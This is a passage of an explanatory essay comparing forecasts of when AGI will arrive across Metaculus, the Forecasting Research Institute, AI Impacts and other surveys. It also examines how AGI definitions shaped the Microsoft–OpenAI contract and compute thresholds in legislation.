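1. Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a former contest for conversation programs.
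2. Score at least 90% on Winogrande or a similar test of common sense.
3. Score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the usual controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

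The system must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers or describe what is happening in the game, so a developer can't just combine four separate programs. A public demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

The median forecast is September 2027, even though these tasks look modest beside what GPT-6 Astra can do, perhaps partly because of the conditions attached to them. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen far more than ten SAT exams, and companies have little to gain from showing that their models can finish a video game from 1984. The forecast therefore depends partly on when someone will choose to demonstrate such a system and how strictly the judges will read the rules.

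The forecasters seem to take seriously the possibility that one already exists. They put a 25% chance on a date before September 23, 2026, which had passed when Metaculus showed that figure. This isn't a mistake, because the answer is the date when the developers first described the system publicly, even if the judges approve it much later. (Some users may also have left old forecasts in place.)

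Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, posed the harder question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a betting market that copies its criteria, gives the first of them as a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges try to catch the machine out. The others include answering questions and assembling a model, as the wording that Matuschak quotes in his notes indicates. In full, they require a system to:

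- assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a large multiple-choice test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues devised
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

At least some people must be able to do each task, which is a looser condition than "typical college-educated human". The biggest addition is the model car. A software-only system could not pass without a robot to control, however well it reasoned.

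Forecasts on both questions changed quickly during 2026:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 20, 2026 (Metaculus) | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 26, 2026 | August 23, 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 26, 2026 (Metaculus) | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

Between July and October, the first median moved almost a year earlier and the second about two years earlier. Astra was released during those months. Because the two questions stayed the same, the shift mostly reflects users changing their minds about how fast AI is improving.

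### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also asks superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

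- It outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

This standard is much harder to meet than the criteria in either Metaculus question, except for the model car requirement. A system that beat nine out of ten accountants, lawyers and programmers but only half of all translators would fail.

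The institute first asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median answer was 80% in both groups. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' median year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. News reports often quote such figures without mentioning that assumption.

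The 2050 figure is therefore not the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. A rough calculation gives that year:

1. The chance of agreement by 2050 is about 80% × 50%, or 40%.
2. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%.
3. The experts gave a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Halfway between those two figures is 62.5%, so the year is around 2057 or 2058.

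This treats the group's median answers as one person's and assumes that the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. Under those assumptions, removing the condition delays the experts' date by seven or eight years.

Panelists' answers also depend on when they expect the panel to agree that AGI exists. An expert who thinks the right kind of system will appear in 2040, but that her colleagues will argue about it until 2046, should answer 2046. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report of an earlier panel result after critics pointed out that people had been asked to predict what panelists would say, not what would happen. The same caution applies here, especially as researchers still disagree about whether to call the systems of 2026 AGI.

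### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts surveyed them in October 2023 and asked about AGI in two ways without using the term.

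Respondents to one version of the question gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence," meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the other version, the median was 2116 for "full automation of labor," meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

The dates for full automation and high-level machine intelligence ought to be close together. A nurse's job consists of tasks such as giving injections, noticing that a patient looks worse, calming a frightened family and deciding which task to do next. If machines can do every one of those better and more cheaply than she can, it is hard to see what part of nursing is left. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, and it might arrive earlier, since some tasks are not part of anyone's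 job.

Instead it came 69 years later. AI Impacts noted that the two questions got very different answers "as always", so the gap can't be due to an unusual group of respondents in 2023.

The order of the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about priests or prime ministers will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task", which may call to mind a long list of tests. Respondents may also have thought about whether patients would accept a robot surgeon, although they were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption.

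These explanations are plausible, but nobody has shown which is right, even after the next survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The median forecast was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. Both dates had moved earlier, but the gap was still 56 years. According to Portfolio, the researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked may contribute.

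Replacing "task" with "occupation" in the question changed researchers' forecasts far more than eight years of progress that included ChatGPT. The median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 in the first survey in 2016 to 2042 in the 2024 survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that almost all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to at least 2023.

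One response is to combine the two sets of answers, as AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does for the 2023 survey. This makes sense if both questions imperfectly measure the same belief, but less sense if respondents thought they were about different events, because the combined date would then describe neither event.

The sample is another reason for caution. About 10% of the people invited to the latest survey responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those invited by mistake. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew names from. Those researchers may well expect faster progress than most, so the two biases could partly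 cancel out. The answers were also more than a year and a half old when published, and they predate every system that people now cite as evidence that AGI is here.

### From the least to the most demanding

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a poll of 103 researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in early October 2026. The poll used a looser definition of AGI than the other surveys: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years. The exact percentages mean little because this was a small poll by a news outlet, but it is the only one of these surveys in which respondents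 could say that AGI had already arrived.

The table puts the criteria in rough order of difficulty.

| Question | What the system must do | Physical tasks? | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tasks that are easy for a college-educated person | No | September 2027 |
| Cybernews | A wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained person | No | 2029 to 2031 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Four harder tasks, including building a model car | Yes | November 2030 |
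| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | No | 2050 for experts, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Do every job better and more cheaply than people | Yes | 2098 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | Yes | 2042 |

The order is only approximate. A system that beat nearly every lawyer and accountant would meet the institute's definition but could still fail the harder Metaculus question because it couldn't handle physical objects.

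In the first five rows, the dates get later as the criteria get harder, but the most demanding criterion has a median of 2042. That is eight years earlier than the date the institute's experts gave for a system that can leave out physical work, skip a tenth of the tasks in each job and cost five times as much as a person. The institute's experts had also seen over a year more of progress when they answered. The definitions can't explain the gap, since the harder criterion should have the later date. The two groups may disagree about the pace of progress, the institute's date may be later because its panel had to agree, or the phrase "every task" may invite early answers.

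### Disagreement about meaning and about pace

Real disagreement about the pace of AI progress is easier to find when everyone answers the same precise question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups were predicting results on METR's time-horizon tests, so different ideas of general intelligence can't explain the gap.

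The same survey suggests that respondents underestimated how fast AI would progress. When it began on April 20, 2026, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two. This is a reason to give less weight to forecasts made before that result, though one surprising result on software tasks doesn't show that 2050 is too late for AGI.

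Asking the same people about different definitions would isolate the effect of the definition. Metaculus comes fairly close, since about 1,800 users have answered its easier question and 1,900 the harder one, and many probably answered both. The medians are a little over three years apart. But the middle half of the forecast for the harder system spans more than eight years, from March 2028 to October 2036, so a lot of uncertainty remains about when a system will pass, even though Metaculus has specified the test down to a model car.

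Forecasters' answers can still combine oddly because of how the questions are labeled. Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will follow, and the median is 28 months. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first *general* AI system. Adding medians is not strictly valid, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. But anyone who reads the headings as successive stages, from weakly general to general to superintelligent AI, will find superintelligence forecast before general AI.

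Company leaders often forecast AGI without giving criteria for it. According to Huxiu, a week before Astra's launch Sam Altman told *TIME* that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. At about the same time, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had come 80% of the way. Chen's figure can't be right or wrong until someone says what it measures. If it means 80% of the tasks in office jobs, the evidence from freelance work is against it. It could also mean 80% of the ideas researchers will need, but nobody could know that.

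### Whether any forecast requires self-directed problem solving

None of these questions mentions finding or framing problems. On Metaculus, people choose the tasks for the system and decide what counts as success. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous*, a comment on an effective altruism forum, describes a hypothetical case in which someone fine-tunes GPT-5 on SAT questions, Winogrande and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be a single network, as the easier question requires, but its owners would have done most of the problem solving before the test, and the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks.

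Another small betting market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, raises the similar worry that a rigid model unable to create new capabilities for itself might still meet the harder question's criteria. Bettors put the chance that the market's creator won't feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI at 76%, but so few people have bet that this figure reflects little more than a handful of opinions.

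The institute's definition comes closer, because many professionals choose problems as part of their work. A head of research decides which projects to start, and a good auditor notices things nobody asked her to look for. But a system only has to beat people on 90% of the tasks in each job. If choosing problems makes up less than a tenth of those tasks, the system could leave that part to people and still qualify.

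AI Impacts' two questions, which set the most demanding criteria of the surveys, do include self-directed problem solving, but only by implication. Choosing a good research problem is presumably part of "every task", and a machine that replaced scientists would have to do it unaided. It is impossible to tell how many respondents had this in mind, or whether it explains why the date for replacing every occupation is so late.

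### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on what "AGI" meant. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and its total commitment had reached $13 billion by January 2023, according to Huxiu. In return, it got the right to sell OpenAI's models and a share of the revenue. But OpenAI insisted that if its board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology that came afterward. This was meant to keep something so important from becoming one company's property.

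In its public description of the arrangement, OpenAI said its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and repeated the charter's phrase about outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Huxiu says the contract never clearly defined AGI. Even the charter's wording would have left the companies to argue over how to measure "most". OpenAI also stood to gain from its own board's decision.

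The agreement then changed several times, as Huxiu tells it:

| When | What could end Microsoft's rights | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| From the early investments | A declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 | Also, reportedly, a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit | A financial calculation |
| October 2025 | A declaration of AGI that outsiders had confirmed | An independent panel of experts |
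| April 2026 | The end of a fixed term: 2032 for the license, 2030 for the revenue share | The calendar |

The profit test had the advantage that accountants could apply it, but it measured commercial success, which depends on prices, competitors and advertising as well as on what a system can do. An ordinary chatbot might eventually pass if it had enough subscribers, and a system that could do any job would fail if OpenAI gave it away.

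Because of the panel, OpenAI could no longer decide by itself that it had reached AGI. That answers the question of who certifies the result, which is one of the questions Aguilera Briones asks about any definition. The panel didn't make the term clearer, and in February 2026 the two companies said jointly that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it had not changed. With billions of dollars at stake, the experts would have had to settle an argument that researchers haven't settled among themselves.

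By then, though, the panel's answer mattered less. The companies had announced in October 2025 that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would extend through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. If the panel had confirmed AGI, the main effect would have been to end the revenue share and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

If OpenAI's board had formally declared Astra to be AGI, the effect would have depended on the contract terms in force. Under the original terms, the declaration could have cut Microsoft off from later models, even if other researchers disagreed. Under the October 2025 terms, it would have gone to the expert panel, which would have had good grounds to reject it if it used the charter's definition. Under the terms in force when Astra came out, it would have had no effect. Greg Brockman was referring to this change in the briefing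 remarks that Siegler quotes. Huxiu declines to infer a motive from the order of events, which is right because companies have many commercial reasons to prefer a fixed date.

Fixed dates such as 2032 are unambiguous, but they have nothing to do with the danger that the original clause was supposed to guard against. If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that meets every definition of AGI, Microsoft will keep its license for another four years.

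### What legislators use instead

Legislators have a similar problem, because a court can enforce a duty that begins with AGI only if it can tell when AGI has arrived. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" AI models, which show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, a description chatbots met years ago. The act has stricter rules for models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same kind of threshold, set at 10²⁶.

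A regulator can use a company's records to check whether a model's training exceeded a computation threshold, without deciding what intelligence is. But the amount of computation is a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, a developer can build a more capable model with less computation, so a threshold that covers the most powerful systems one year may not cover equally powerful ones a few years later.

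The US defense authorization act for 2026 requires the Department of Defense to set up a steering committee on AI more advanced than any existing system, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI. The vagueness of the term does less harm there than in the Microsoft contract, because the committee can start planning before anyone agrees on what counts as AGI, and no company gains or loses a license when a system achieves it.
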